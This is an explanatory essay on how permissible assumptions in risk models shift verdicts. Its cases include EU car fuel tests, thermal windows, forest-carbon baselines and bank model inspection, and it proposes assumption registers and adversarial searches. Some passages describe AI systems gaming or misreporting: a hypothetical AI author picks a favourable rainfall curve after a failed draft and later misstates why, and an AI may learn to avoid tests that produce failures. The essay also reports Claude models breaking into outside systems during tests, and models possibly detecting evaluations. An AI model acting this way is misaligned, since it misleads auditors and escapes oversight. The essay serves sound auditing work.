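Volkswagen's "defeat device" is a separate matter because it was illegal. In September 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency accused the company of selling diesel cars that emitted up to 40 times the permitted level of nitrogen oxides on the road. According to a European Environment Agency guide to vehicle emissions, the software monitored conditions such as speed and air pressure to recognise a test, ran the emission controls properly during the test, and cut them back or switched them off afterwards. Volkswagen admitted this, and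 by July 2022 the scandal had cost it more than €32 billion, according to Insurance Journal's *VW Sees EU Top Court Ruling Against Its Emissions Software as Confirmation* (2022).

Finding such software proves deception, as would finding a mismatch between the dam's rainfall record and the original gauge log. But a carmaker that tested a car on hard, narrow tyres usually broke no rule.

### Twenty minutes on rollers

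Until 2017 the EU approved new cars using a laboratory test called the New European Driving Cycle. The car stood on rollers and followed a fixed pattern of speeds for just under 20 minutes, covering 11 kilometres at an average of 33 kilometres an hour. The carbon dioxide (CO2) it emitted during the test became its official figure. This also gave its fuel consumption, because nearly all the carbon in fuel ends up as CO2. From 2009 the EU set binding limits on the average official figure of each carmaker's new cars, and many governments based car taxes on the official figures too.

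The test was therefore a physical world model, a short stand-in for all the driving a car would do, and the limit was the specification. The carmaker also supplied one of the model's most important inputs, how strongly the rollers should resist the car to match the air and the road. It measured this with a coast-down test, in which it drove the car up to speed on a track, put it in neutral and recorded how it slowed down. The further the car rolled, the less the rollers resisted it in the laboratory, and the less fuel it burned there.

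The rules left many details open. TNO (2012), a Dutch research organisation, gave charging the battery before the test as one example, and the European Environment Agency describes most of the others:

| Permitted choice | Why it lowered the official figure | Closest kind of assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Low-resistance tyres at high pressure, on a smooth track | The car rolled further in the coast-down test | Prior |
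| Extra equipment listed as fitted by the dealer | The test car was lighter | Boundary |
| Battery charged beforehand | Some of the energy came from before the test began | Boundary |
| A test room at the warm end of the allowed range | The engine had less friction to overcome | Excluded behaviour |
| Driving up to 2 km/h below the set speed | The car needed less power | Simplification |
| Standard resistance values in place of measured ones | A van with high drag could use a typical value | Simplification |

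This is only loosely like choosing a prior, since nobody wrote down a probability. But the resistance of the cars customers would drive was uncertain, and the carmaker could choose conditions that put it at the low end of the range.

Carmakers also gained from other omissions that were part of the test itself, whether or not they had chosen them. Air conditioning, heated seats and entertainment systems all stayed off during the test, so as more cars came with these features, the official figure missed more of the fuel that cars used.

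Each choice had a small effect. In a study for the European Commission, TNO estimated that using every permitted flexibility in the coast-down test would lower CO2 emissions by about 4.5%, according to the European Environment Agency. Zemo's *TNO report says that CO2 reductions are overstated due to test-cycle 'flexibilities'* reports that TNO's work for the Commission also attributed at least a third of the official improvement, or 9 grams per kilometre, to how carmakers handled the test procedures.

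### From 8% to about 40%

The International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a research group, compared official figures with fuel use on the road. It defined the gap as

gap = (road emissions − official emissions) / official emissions

so a car rated at 100 grams per kilometre that emits 139 on the road has a gap of 39%. Tietge, Díaz and colleagues (2019), in *From Laboratory to Road*, combined 15 sources covering about 1.3 million cars in eight countries. The sources included company fuel cards, magazine road tests and Spritmonitor, a German website where drivers record their mileage and how much fuel they buy. The average gap rose from about 8% for cars from 2001 to 40% in 2016 and 39% in 2017.

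The exact size of the gap depends on the data and the method. Company cars had a larger gap than private cars in 2017 (42% against 36%), probably because their drivers spend more time on motorways and have less reason to save fuel. A later ICCT report, *On the way to 'real-world' CO2 values?* (Díaz, Tietge and Dornoff, 2026), puts the gap at 4% in 2001 and around 37% at its peak in 2016. Both reports show the same large increase.

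Average official emissions fell from 170 grams per kilometre in 2001 to 119 in 2017, a drop of 51 grams. Estimates based on Spritmonitor's gap show road emissions falling from 182 to 163, a drop of 19 grams. By this estimate, the other 32 grams, about 63% of the official improvement, did not occur in real driving.

Drivers' habits don't explain the growing gap well. People who record their fuel use may not be typical, but that would widen the gap only if they had become steadily less typical. ICCT's *From Laboratory to Road* (2017) also compared driving styles on Spritmonitor. The gap was 7 percentage points smaller for economical drivers than for balanced drivers, and 9 points larger for fast drivers, but it grew for all three groups. The gap also tended to jump when a carmaker introduced a new generation of a model. A redesigned car goes through the test again, but its buyers probably drive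 much as before.

The timing also suggests that carmakers contributed to the gap. It grew faster after the EU proposed binding limits in 2007, and levelled off after carmakers met their 2015 target. Tietge and colleagues mention other possible reasons for the plateau, including falling diesel sales and carmakers having used up the old test's flexibilities.

Estimates differ on how much of the gap came from the test procedure. Tietge and colleagues cite research that attributes more than a third of it to the coast-down values and more than half to laboratory tolerances and flexibilities. The review *Fuel consumption and CO2 emissions from passenger cars in Europe* puts the contribution of the procedure's margins at 10% to 20% and the total gap at about 40%. Even if the 10% to 20% means percentage points, the margins explain at most half of the gap, so traffic, weather and driving style could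 explain more of it than the first estimate allows.

A third of a 39% gap is 13 percentage points, nearly three times the effect TNO thought the permitted coast-down choices could have. TNO may have underestimated that effect, the cars sold may have differed from the test cars, or some carmakers may have gone beyond the rules. Outsiders had trouble telling these explanations apart, because regulators did not verify the coast-down values and the public could not see them. Independent laboratories that measured cars' resistance got higher values than the carmakers had submitted. Carmakers also paid the companies that ran the approval tests, which gave those companies a reason to be accommodating.

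### A known gap that still passed

In 2012 the ICCT reported that the gap between laboratory and on-road fuel use had tripled from 7% in 2001 to 21% in 2010, and the gap still went on to nearly double. Under EU law only the laboratory figure counted, so a carmaker could meet its limit however much fuel its cars used on the road. When the Commission assessed the limits for 2021, it acknowledged the gap but allowed for only 19.5%.

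If an auditor reports that a favourable assumption in a world model halved the estimated risk, the report won't protect anyone if the rules still allow the original verdict to stand.

The EU began replacing the old test in September 2017 with the Worldwide Harmonized Light Vehicles Test Procedure. The new test is longer and faster, counts the weight of optional equipment and corrects for the battery's charge. Tsiakmakis, Fontaras and colleagues (2017), in *From NEDC to WLTP*, estimated that it would raise a conventional car's official figure by 21% on average. That would shrink a 39% gap to about 15% (1.39 / 1.21 = 1.15) without any change to the car.

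Since 2021 new cars have carried meters that record their fuel use. Using data from these meters, Díaz and colleagues found a gap of 18% for cars registered in 2021 and 19% for those registered in 2023, excluding plug-in hybrids. Spritmonitor data show a gap of only 11% to 12% for the same years. The Commission's own figures for 2021 were 23.7% for petrol cars and 18.1% for diesels, according to Agence Europe's *CO2 emissions from cars around 20% higher in real-life conditions*. The new test is clearly more realistic, but it has loopholes of its own. One is inflated starting values, which Transport & Environment's *Ending the cheating and collusion* warned about. Another is the share of electric driving the test assumes for plug-in hybrids.

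The meters give regulators a record of how each approved car model performs in use, which they lacked under the old test. By the end of 2026, the Commission must assess whether it could use that record to adjust carmakers' official results from 2030. A dam regulator could check inflows and gate failures in a similar way, but not rare floods.

### Who gained and who lost

Reynaert and Sallee (2021), in *Who Benefits When Firms Game Corrective Policies?*, concluded that car buyers gained on balance from carmakers' gaming of the test, even though Tietge and colleagues estimate that the gap between official and actual fuel use cost the average driver about €400 a year in unexpected fuel. Gaming the test costs carmakers less than making cars more efficient. If they pass on part of the saving, buyers pay less than they would if carmakers had met the limits honestly. Misleading official figures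 also lead buyers to choose cars that suit their needs less well. In Reynaert and Sallee's simulations of the European market, the lower prices outweighed this harm under a wide range of assumptions, even for buyers who were fooled.

The losses fell mostly on other people. The Cato Institute's research summary *Who Benefits When Firms Game Corrective Policies* values the missing emission cuts across Europe at about $1.2 billion a year from 2010 to 2014, at $40 per ton of carbon. Tietge and colleagues cite an estimate that 11 European countries lost about €10 billion in car taxes in 2016. Carmakers that reported realistic figures also lost, because their rivals could meet the same limits more cheaply.

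So an auditor shouldn't rely on an author's customers to complain. If a lenient world model lets the dam's operator store more water and sell cheaper electricity, electricity buyers benefit while the lower town carries the risk.

### Thermal windows

In road tests cited by the European Environment Agency, the newest diesel cars also emitted about 560 milligrams of nitrogen oxides per kilometre, seven times the legal limit of 80. One reason was a practice that many carmakers defended as lawful.

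Diesel engines reduce nitrogen oxides partly by feeding some of the exhaust back into the engine, which lowers the combustion temperature. The recirculated exhaust can leave deposits that damage parts. EU law prohibits devices that weaken emission controls in normal use, except where a device is needed to protect the engine. Carmakers used this exception to justify a "thermal window", a range of outdoor temperatures in which the controls work fully.

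The temperature window in the Volkswagen software that reached the EU's top court ran from 15 to 33 degrees Celsius, according to AFP's *EU court rules Volkswagen emissions software illegal* (2022). Outside it, the engine recirculated less and less exhaust, and eventually none, according to the law firm Hogan Lovells. The old laboratory test typically started at about 23 degrees, inside the window, but the European Environment Agency gives 14 degrees, just outside it, as more representative of average temperatures in Europe.

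The thermal window is an excluded behaviour that grew to apply too often. A rule that protects an engine on a few freezing mornings is reasonable, and a reviewer who saw only the reason for it would probably accept it. The German approval authority did accept this software, which came in an update.

On 14 July 2022 the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that software which weakens emission control at normal temperatures during most of the year is a prohibited defeat device (*Software in diesel vehicles which reduces the effectiveness of the emission control*, 2022). Buyers in Austria had brought the cases to cancel their purchases, and the court held that EU law did not rule this out. Volkswagen maintained that the ruling confirmed its software was legal. That reading depended on an exception for protecting the engine, which national courts still had to apply to particular cars.

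The ruling suggests that an auditor of a world model can check how much of the system's normal operation an exclusion covers, as well as whether there is a good reason for it. Suppose the dam model leaves out days when any sensor is under maintenance, because staff then work the gates by hand. That may be fine if it excludes two days a year, but not if it excludes 200.

### Forests that might have fallen

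With cars, anyone can eventually compare the official figure with the road. A forest-carbon project depends on a number that nobody can ever observe. Its developer protects a forest and sells credits, each standing for one tonne of CO2 kept out of the air, to companies that want to offset their own emissions. The number of credits depends on a baseline, which is a forecast of the deforestation that would have happened without the project:

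credits = (baseline deforestation − actual deforestation) × CO2 per hectare

In an invented example, a developer forecasts that a forest will lose 2,000 hectares a year, the forest actually loses 500, and each hectare holds 400 tonnes. The project earns 600,000 credits a year. With a forecast of 1,000 hectares it would earn 200,000, and with a forecast of 500 it would earn none. Halving the forecast removes two thirds of the credits because they are based on the difference between forecast and actual loss.

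For years, the developer usually wrote this forecast. Approved methods let it choose a reference region with similar forest, measure how fast that region had lost trees, and project that rate forward. The choice of region is a model boundary, and extending a past rate into the future is a simplification. The forecast could also leave out changes that would have slowed deforestation anyway, such as stricter policing, and those changes are then excluded behaviours. Each choice needed a justification and an outside audit, but a developer that could defend several regions had a reason to prefer the one that had lost trees fastest.

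West and colleagues (2023), in *Action needed to make carbon offsets from forest conservation work for climate change mitigation*, tested the forecasts against what happened later at 26 project sites in six countries. For each site they built a "synthetic control", a weighted mix of unprotected areas chosen to resemble the site before the project began. They used later deforestation in that mix to estimate what the site would have lost without protection. Most projects had not significantly reduced deforestation, and the rest had reduced it by much less than they claimed. The 18 projects with enough public information had expected to generate up to 89 million credits by 2020. West and colleagues estimated that only 5.4 million credits, about 6%, matched real reductions.

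Verra, the largest registry of such credits, objected that synthetic controls did not properly represent conditions in the project areas. *Serious errors impair an assessment of forest carbon projects* (Mitchard et al., 2023) argued that West and colleagues had used unsuitable forest data and poorly matched comparison areas, and had made calculation errors that biased the results against the projects. Mitchard had co-founded a forest-mapping company, but the objection about matching is serious regardless. A synthetic control is itself a model with permissible assumptions, and a site near a new road may face threats that its comparison areas don't.

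The 6% is therefore less certain than the gap for cars, where researchers could measure both sides. But a synthetic control has an advantage over the developers' forecasts because it uses actual deforestation during the project, so it reflects events a forecast would miss, such as a fall in crop prices or a change of government. Developers may have honestly failed to foresee such events, and the study can't distinguish that from a deliberate choice of region.

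Under a method Verra published in November 2023, developers no longer forecast deforestation for their own projects. Verra obtains data for a whole country or province and gives each project a share of the expected loss, based on a map of where the forest is most at risk. Developers, who sell the credits, therefore no longer choose the reference region. Verra still charges a fee for each credit it issues, so it has some stake in a high baseline, though a less direct one than a developer's.

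## What can a register of assumptions reveal?

Verra dealt with biased forecasts by no longer letting developers make them. That won't work for a whole world model, because whoever writes it will have to make many choices. A regulator can instead require the author to record those choices in an assumption register, a structured list of the model's assumptions, the alternatives considered and their effect on the verdict.

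Stating the assumptions is not enough, since the dam author who openly chose the forty-year rainfall record still hid the run that failed. A useful entry also gives the alternatives that a competent reviewer would accept, the evidence, the verdict under each alternative, who made the choice, and whether they had already seen results. For the invented dam with two towns below it, where the limit is 0.0010 and the submitted model gives 0.00067, the entry for rainfall might be:

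| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Assumption | Three-day storms above 200 millimetres follow the light-tailed curve |
| Permissible alternatives | The heavy-tailed curve, or a roughly even mix of the two |
| Evidence | Forty years of gauge readings, which fit both curves equally well |
| Effect on the verdict | Light tail 0.00067 (pass), mix 0.0009 (pass), heavy tail 0.0011 (fail) |
| Who chose it | The AI author, in draft 14 |
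| Results already known? | Yes. Draft 9 used the heavy tail and failed |

An auditor should read everything else differently depending on which results the author already knew when choosing an assumption. Choosing a light tail is debatable even if the author does it before running anything. If the author chooses it after the heavy tail has failed, they may have done so to get the verdict they wanted, and an auditor can reasonably ask for much better evidence.

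Whether an assumption changes the verdict can depend on which model the reviewer starts from. None of the author's four choices changes the verdict when added alone to the careful reference model, but undoing either of two choices in the submitted model makes the controller fail. Restoring the lower town raises the estimate to 0.0013, and restoring the heavy tail raises it to 0.0011. The controller still passes if operators can err (0.00096) or if the model uses hourly steps (0.00084), but it fails with both changes (0.0012). Authors should therefore measure effects from the model they submit, though a register with one assumption per entry can still miss a combination that changes the verdict.

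### What nuclear and bank regulators ask for

American nuclear operators already keep something close to a register. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC)'s *Guidance on the Treatment of Uncertainties Associated with PRAs* (NUREG-1855, 2009; current revision 2017) explains how to handle uncertainty in probabilistic risk assessments (PRAs). For each uncertain modelling choice, the operator and the NRC should both understand which part of the assessment it affects, what the analyst assumed, how that assumption changes the result, and whether it errs on the safe side.

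The operator then drops the choices that don't bear on the decision at hand and calculates which of the rest could change that decision if replaced by a credible alternative. Those are the key assumptions. An alternative is credible if it has a sound technical basis that experts in the field would broadly accept, which is close to the definition of a permissible assumption.

The four items leave out who made the choice and what they already knew. The guidance also generally doesn't count the level of detail as a model uncertainty, because the analyst could always add more. The dam's daily time step might therefore not count, though the power industry's companion reports do cover such choices. And an analyst who adopts a "consensus model", one with a published basis that peers have reviewed and widely adopted, mostly no longer has to examine the uncertainty. The tsunami method that TEPCO used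 in 2002 came from its profession's society, so it might well have qualified as a consensus model under a rule like this.

A separate NRC guide lets staff skip an in-depth review of the whole assessment and focus on the key assumptions and problems that peer reviewers have raised. This saves a lot of work, but an assumption missing from the list may get very little attention.

For banks, the best-known American guidance on model risk was SR 11-7, issued in 2011. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) replaced it on 17 April. The new text, *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, has only two sentences on documentation in general, but it still treats documenting key modelling choices, assumptions and data selection as sound practice. It also keeps the idea of "effective challenge", which means criticism from experts who are independent of the model's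 developers and have enough standing to force changes.

Banks don't have to follow any of this guidance. *Model Risk Management* (2026), a bulletin from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, confirms that supervisors will not criticize a bank for ignoring it, although they can still act against unsafe practices. The guidance also excludes generative and agentic AI as too new and fast-changing. It would presumably still cover a conventional risk model that an AI agent wrote, but not the agent itself. The agencies said in April that they would soon ask for information on how banks use AI.

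Neither regulator's guidance has much about motive. Andrea Saltelli and colleagues addressed it in 2013, when they proposed sensitivity auditing. In ordinary sensitivity analysis, an analyst varies a model's inputs and measures how the output changes. Under their proposal, reviewers also ask who wanted the model and why, look for assumptions that nobody wrote down, and check whether the model answers the right question. At the dam, such a reviewer would first ask why the model stops 20 kilometres downstream, and then calculate what happens at 25.

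### What software can extract

Software can fill in part of a register by itself. Lean can list every axiom a theorem depends on, and a similar tool could list a probabilistic program's distributions, fixed numbers, input files and permitted ranges. In the dam model, it would find the light-tailed curve, the daily time step and any failure probability of exactly zero. It would miss the lower town, because the program has no variable for it. It also couldn't supply the reasons for a choice or the alternatives to it, since the code contains only what the author chose.

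Some assumptions are present in the code but easy to overlook. NUREG-1855 gives the example of two valves, either of which is enough to keep a system working. Analysts estimate both failure probabilities from the same data, so if the data make one valve look too reliable, they do the same for the other. The average chance of both failing is 6.0 in a million if an analyst allows for this, but 2.3 in a million if the analyst treats the two estimates as independent. An analyst can assume independence without stating it anywhere.

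*ForkSCOPE* (Balaji, Yeltekin and Zheng, 2026) defines a "silent decision" as a choice that appears in an analyst's code but not in the write-up. The paper's tool, also called ForkSCOPE, uses language models to extract each decision, and the lines of code that implement it, from a large collection of AI-written analyses of one question. It gives matching choices the same label, then groups choices that exclude each other into "forks". If the tool were run on many drafts of the dam model, light and heavy tails would form one fork. Another AI agent tries to refute the findings, and a person settles the unclear cases.

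Balaji and colleagues avoid starting from a fixed list of decision types, because such lists miss too much. When Bertran and colleagues sorted the decisions in their AI analyses into a fixed taxonomy, about a third of the 1,120 items they recovered fitted no category, and in one example a decision outside the taxonomy changed the conclusion. In Breznau and colleagues' 2022 study of human teams, which Balaji and colleagues cite, the decisions the researchers had identified explained only 2.6% of the variation in results, and about 95% remained unexplained. A fully completed register could therefore still omit most of what determines the verdict.

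ForkSCOPE's display hides how each option would change the outcome, so that reviewers don't favour the options whose results they like. An auditor whose register puts the verdict next to every alternative could likewise hide the verdicts until reviewers have decided which alternatives are permissible, and only then show which ones make the controller fail.

The tool can find a fork only where at least two analyses differ. If every draft of the dam model stops at 20 kilometres, there is no fork, and the lower town stays out of the register until somebody who knows the valley mentions it.

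### The author's account and the system's logs

An AI author could fill in a register sincerely but incorrectly, because the reason it writes afterwards may not be what led to its choice. Miao and colleagues' agents gave sound reasons for adding controls, and their bias was visible only in the logs.

So the author should supply the reasons and alternatives, but the software around it should record who chose what, when, and after which results. For the dam, the software should save every draft and every run of the verifier somewhere the author can't edit. If the author claims in the register to have chosen the light tail before seeing any results, but the log contains three earlier failures, the auditor can point to a false statement, which would be impossible with only the permissible assumptions to examine. Ammann wants ARIA's tools to similarly keep branches and dead ends alongside the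 successful path.

Logs can be incomplete too. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its Claude models had broken into other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. Anthropic had searched about 141,000 transcripts for such cases. In August, while gathering transcripts for METR, a group that evaluates AI systems, it found a set that the search had missed. This set contained a fourth incident, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). A wider search of about 481 million transcripts found nothing else as serious. An auditor of world models would likewise need a count of every run, not just the logs the operator thought were relevant.

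Even a complete log holds only what a model writes down, and a model may settle on a choice without writing out its reasons.

### Should auditors see the discarded drafts?

Without the discarded drafts, auditors can't tell a lucky draft from a typical one. But an author who knows that auditors will see everything may decide to find out less. *Regulating a Model* (Leitner and Yilmaz, 2017) shows how this can happen with a bank.

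In their example, a bank owes $1 and has $1 in cash, which it can spend on a project that pays either $2 or nothing. The chance of success and the value of the bank's other assets depend on which of four equally likely states the world is in. The regulator cares about the project's total expected profit, but the shareholders care only about their own share. If the project fails, the lenders bear part of the loss.

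| In dollars, except the chance of success | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 | State 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of success | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| Bank's other assets | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.8 | 1.0 |
| Total expected profit | −0.80 | −0.20 | −0.20 | 0.60 |
| Expected loss passed to lenders | 0.63 | 0.42 | 0.12 | 0 |
| Shareholders' expected profit | −0.17 | 0.22 | −0.08 | 0.60 |

In state 2, the project loses 20 cents on average (2 × 0.4 − 1). But it fails 60% of the time, leaving the lenders 70 cents short, so they lose 42 cents on average (0.6 × 0.7) and the shareholders gain 22 cents on average. The bank therefore wants to invest in states 2 and 4, while the regulator wants it to invest only in state 4.

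The bank can build a precise model that identifies the state, or a coarse one that shows only whether it is state 1. Suppose the regulator inspects every model the bank builds:

- With the precise model, the regulator allows the project only in state 4, and shareholders expect 0.25 × 0.60 = 0.15.
- With the coarse model, the regulator allows it in states 2, 3 and 4, where the average total profit is positive. Shareholders expect 0.25 × (0.22 − 0.08 + 0.60) = 0.185.

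Under full inspection, the bank does better by building only the coarse model, so everyone knows less. If the regulator instead inspects only what the bank chooses to show, the bank builds both models, shows the coarse one and privately uses the precise one to avoid state 3. Shareholders then expect 0.205. Total expected profit also rises, from 0.05 to 0.10, so the regulator does better by not inspecting everything.

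The result reverses if the bank owes only $0.80. Less of the loss then falls on lenders, and shareholders expect 0.15 from the precise model but 0.125 from the coarse one. The bank builds the precise model even under full inspection, and total expected profit reaches 0.15, the highest possible. Leitner and Yilmaz conclude more generally that full inspection works best when a bank's private gain from information is very large or very small, and that a regulator may do better by inspecting less when the gain is moderate.

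In the dam example, the operator resembles the bank more than the AI author does. An operator who expects auditors to read every draft could tell the AI never to try the heavy-tailed curve, and then nobody would learn that the controller fails under it. An AI author could also learn to avoid such tests if its developers rewarded it for logs with few failures.

The example assumes that the regulator can't produce information itself or tell the bank which models to build. These assumptions mostly don't hold for AI-written models. An auditor with the river records and the controller could require a run with each rainfall curve or do the runs itself, and these would probably be cheap, as they were for Miao and colleagues' agents. An operator who secretly kept a better flood model might run the dam more carefully, just as the bank stays out of state 3, but people downstream shouldn't have to rely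 on that.

Auditors should therefore see the discarded drafts and set a minimum list of alternatives that every author must try. They shouldn't count failed drafts against authors, or authors will stop producing them. Leitner and Yilmaz also found that banks produce more information when public models are better, which is a reason for a dam regulator to publish its own rainfall analysis.

### Outsiders checking a developer's argument

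AI companies have begun to let outsiders check written arguments about risk. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, divides its argument that misalignment poses a low risk of catastrophe into eight numbered claims. One is that "threat modeling is sufficient", which is much like claiming that no town is missing from the dam model. The report also lists limitations, including that models may detect tests more often than Anthropic believes. Critics can challenge each claim separately, even though the report isn't a formal world model.

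In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, written for METR in October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave their best guess that Anthropic was right about the low risk, but mainly because its models' capabilities were limited, and less because of its safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". A simple pass or fail would leave out why the risk was low. If it is low because capabilities are limited, the argument weakens with each more capable model, so a register entry should state when the argument would stop holding.

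Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from the internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted their review, though it redacted nothing. Examples missing from the public version led the reviewers to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested, which a reader with only the public version could not have known.

METR had much more access for its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November. It agreed that catastrophic risk was low, but thought the models had plausibly crossed an early warning threshold. METR had been more critical of the equivalent section of the February report. Its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that the section did not adequately support its conclusion.

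Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that people are discussing audits of AI companies before there is enough to audit, because the companies don't make structured, standardised claims about risk that anyone can cleanly verify or falsify. A register would provide that structure, but not settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control, which she notes are also missing.

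### Would a register have exposed the earlier cases?

A register would have helped in some of the industry cases, but not always where the problem was worst.

| Case | Would a register have exposed it? |
|---|---|
| Banks' trading models | Largely. Banks already published the choices, and entries would have added their effect on reported risk |
| German banks' default estimates | Probably not. The bias was in thousands of separate estimates |
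| The Reactor Safety Study's choice of curve | Yes. An entry would have shown the 500-fold difference for the control rods |
| TEPCO's tsunami height | Only if the regulator had received the 15.7-metre result when TEPCO did |
| The NRC's 50-mile limit | It was already public, along with calculations for greater distances |
| European fuel tests | Yes, but regulators already knew about the gap and the law still counted only the laboratory figure |

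A good register could have made the most difference in the TEPCO case. An entry written in August 2008 would have had to give the established method, the unfavourable alternative and the fact that managers had seen both results before they chose. But TEPCO would have written that entry itself, and it didn't present the 2008 calculations to the regulator until four days before the tsunami. The regulator would have needed to get the result directly from the contractor, just as an auditor of an AI author needs the system's logs.

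The German banks are a harder case for a register. Behn and colleagues found the bias by comparing banks. No single entry could have shown it, because each estimate was plausible on its own and nobody had to change an assumption to produce it.

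## Can an adversarial search find the assumptions that flip a verdict?

A register can't show that an assumption matters unless someone has tried the alternatives. In an adversarial assumption search, an auditor tries to find permissible alternatives that reverse the verdict.

Let A be the set of permissible models, a₀ the submitted model, V(a) the verdict under model a, and d(a, a₀) a measure of how much a differs from a₀. The auditor's problem is then to

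minimise d(a, a₀) over all a in A for which V(a) ≠ V(a₀)

For the dam with two towns below it, the author made four choices with one alternative each, so A contains 2⁴ = 16 models, and d can count the changes. The submitted model passes with 0.00067 against a limit of 0.0010. Restoring either the lower town or the heavy-tailed rainfall curve reverses the verdict, and so does restoring operator error and hourly steps together. Every other set of changes that reverses the verdict includes at least one of these three. The controller fails in 13 of the 16 models.

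Counting changes is a crude measure of distance, because an author can also change an assumption partway. The controller fails once the author puts 73% of the weight on the heavy tail, or once the model includes about half of the floods that reach only the lower town. Such thresholds are easy to find one at a time. In a Bayesian network, a diagram of variables linked by tables of probabilities, the probability of any observation is a linear function of each table entry. *When do Numbers Really Matter?* (2014) uses this to solve for the change in one entry that would make a requirement hold.

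*Finding an ε-Close Minimal Variation of Parameters in Bayesian Networks* (Salmani and Katoen, 2023) changes several entries at once. In its example, a person who tests positive for COVID-19 on two different tests has a 1.1% chance of not being infected, and the requirement is at most 0.9%. Raising one test's sensitivity from 0.72 to about 0.92 and the other's from 0.95 to about 0.97 is enough to meet the requirement. The method worked with up to eight adjustable parameters in networks of about 100 variables.

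The way a search measures the size of a change can hide an assumption that flips the verdict. One of the two measures that Salmani and Katoen use compares probabilities by their ratios, so changing a probability from zero to any other value counts as infinitely large. They therefore don't let the search change entries of zero. But the dam model gives operator error a probability of exactly zero, so an auditor who searched only for small changes by this measure would never test that assumption.

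### Searching model by model

Economists have worked on this problem for decades. In *Let's Take the Con out of Econometrics*, Leamer (1983) complained that his colleagues fitted perhaps thousands of models and reported the ones they liked. He wanted researchers to report the highest and lowest estimates, now known as extreme bounds, that a set of models could produce. He called a conclusion fragile if minor changes in assumptions could reverse it.

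As an example, Leamer used data from 44 US states to study whether executions deter murder. A regression with all the variables suggested that each execution prevented 13 murders. He then tried five views a researcher might hold about which variables every model had to include and which were doubtful. A researcher who insisted on the punishment and economic variables could get anything from 10 to 16 murders prevented per execution, while one who insisted only on the economic variables could get anything from 26 prevented to 12 caused. The sign of the effect could change under three of the five views, so Leamer thought the data were too fragile to support any conclusion.

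Extreme bounds for a linear regression take almost no computation because a formula gives them. McAleer and Pagan, in *What Will Take the Con Out of Econometrics?*, showed that the bounds depend only on a standard test statistic, and concluded that they add nothing to traditional methods. A dam simulator has no such formula, so an auditor has to run it to find the bounds.

In a multiverse analysis, researchers run every combination of reasonable choices they can list. A specification curve sorts the results from lowest to highest and marks the choices behind each one. On the dam's curve, three models would lie below the limit and 13 above it. The number of models doubles with each extra yes-or-no choice, so 20 choices give about a million models and 40 give about a trillion. In *I Just Ran Four Million Regressions*, Sala-i-Martin (1997) calculated that trying every combination he was interested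 in would take his computer about four years, so he tried fewer.

An auditor can save time by changing no more than three assumptions at a time. With 40 choices that takes 10,700 runs, and in the dam example it would find all three of the smallest reversals. It would miss any reversal that needs four changes. An auditor could also predict which models are most likely to fail and run only those. Miao and colleagues trained a program to predict, from an analyst's choices alone, whether an analysis of the immigration survey would find a positive or a negative effect. Given one analysis of each kind, it ranked them correctly 92% of the time, and an auditor could use a similar program.

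Global sensitivity analysis varies all the inputs together and measures how much each contributes to the variation in the result. If each of the dam's four choices is equally likely to go either way, the boundary accounts for 48% of the variance, the prior for 27%, operator error for 13%, the time step for 5%, and combinations of these for the rest. A common scheme needs about 22,000 runs for 20 inputs, with 1,000 samples for each part of the calculation. Analysts often use the ranking to decide which inputs they can safely ignore, which would be a mistake here because the time step ranks last but is one of the two changes in one of the three smallest reversals. The ranking shows how much an input moves the estimate, not whether it moves the estimate across the limit.

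### Searching whole ranges at once

All these methods except extreme bounds test individual models, so a failing model can lie between two that the auditor ran. Parametric model checking avoids this by replacing uncertain probabilities with symbols and checking whole ranges of values. *Parameter Synthesis in Markov Models* (Jansen, Junges and Katoen, 2022) surveys the techniques for doing so. A region of values is accepting if the system passes for every value in it, rejecting if it fails for every value, and otherwise inconclusive. The software splits inconclusive regions into smaller ones and checks those.

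The dam shows how this works with two parameters. Let s be the yearly chance of a great storm, between 0.0048 (the light tail) and 0.0080 (the heavy tail). Let q be the chance that such a storm causes a flood that the model counts, between 0.14 (the submitted model) and 0.28 (with the lower town restored). The risk is s × q, which ranges from 0.00067 to 0.00224, so the whole region is inconclusive. Splitting both ranges in half gives four smaller regions:

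| | q from 0.14 to 0.21 | q from 0.21 to 0.28 |
|---|---|---|
| s from 0.0048 to 0.0064 | 0.00067 to 0.00134: inconclusive | 0.00101 to 0.00179: all fail |
| s from 0.0064 to 0.0080 | 0.00090 to 0.00168: inconclusive | 0.00134 to 0.00224: all fail |

If the software splits the top-left region again, every model in the quarter with the lowest values has a risk of at most 0.00098, so they all pass. This gives the auditor a proof that covers infinitely many models and a map of how far the assumptions can move before the verdict changes.

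Real models are harder because the same parameter can appear in several places, and a high value can help in one and hurt in another. A technique called parameter lifting lets each appearance take its own worst value. This can't wrongly accept a region, but it leaves more regions inconclusive. It works well with up to about 15 parameters, according to Jansen and colleagues. Beyond that, the number of subregions often becomes unmanageable, since halving 15 ranges just once gives 32,768. In tests on three networks with eight parameters each, the software classified 80% to 90% of the space in about 100 to 1,000 seconds. *Parameter Synthesis for Markov Models* (2016) calls full coverage unrealistic and suggests aiming for about 95%. An adversarial search could therefore still miss a reversal in the remaining 5%.

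Two recent papers extend these methods. *Verification of Parametric Markov Automata under Time-bounded Reachability* (2026) covers systems where events happen at random times. Most of its checks of a region took less than a second, but preparing complex models took much longer. *Supermartingale Certificates for Parametric MDPs* (Mallik and Žikelić, 2026) gives the first algorithms for parametric models with general state spaces, which can include continuous quantities such as a water level. Mallik and Žikelić have tried the algorithms only on simple random walks. One of their definitions of a pass lets the controller choose its actions based on the true parameter values. An auditor of the dam couldn't use it, because the controller doesn't know which rainfall curve is right.

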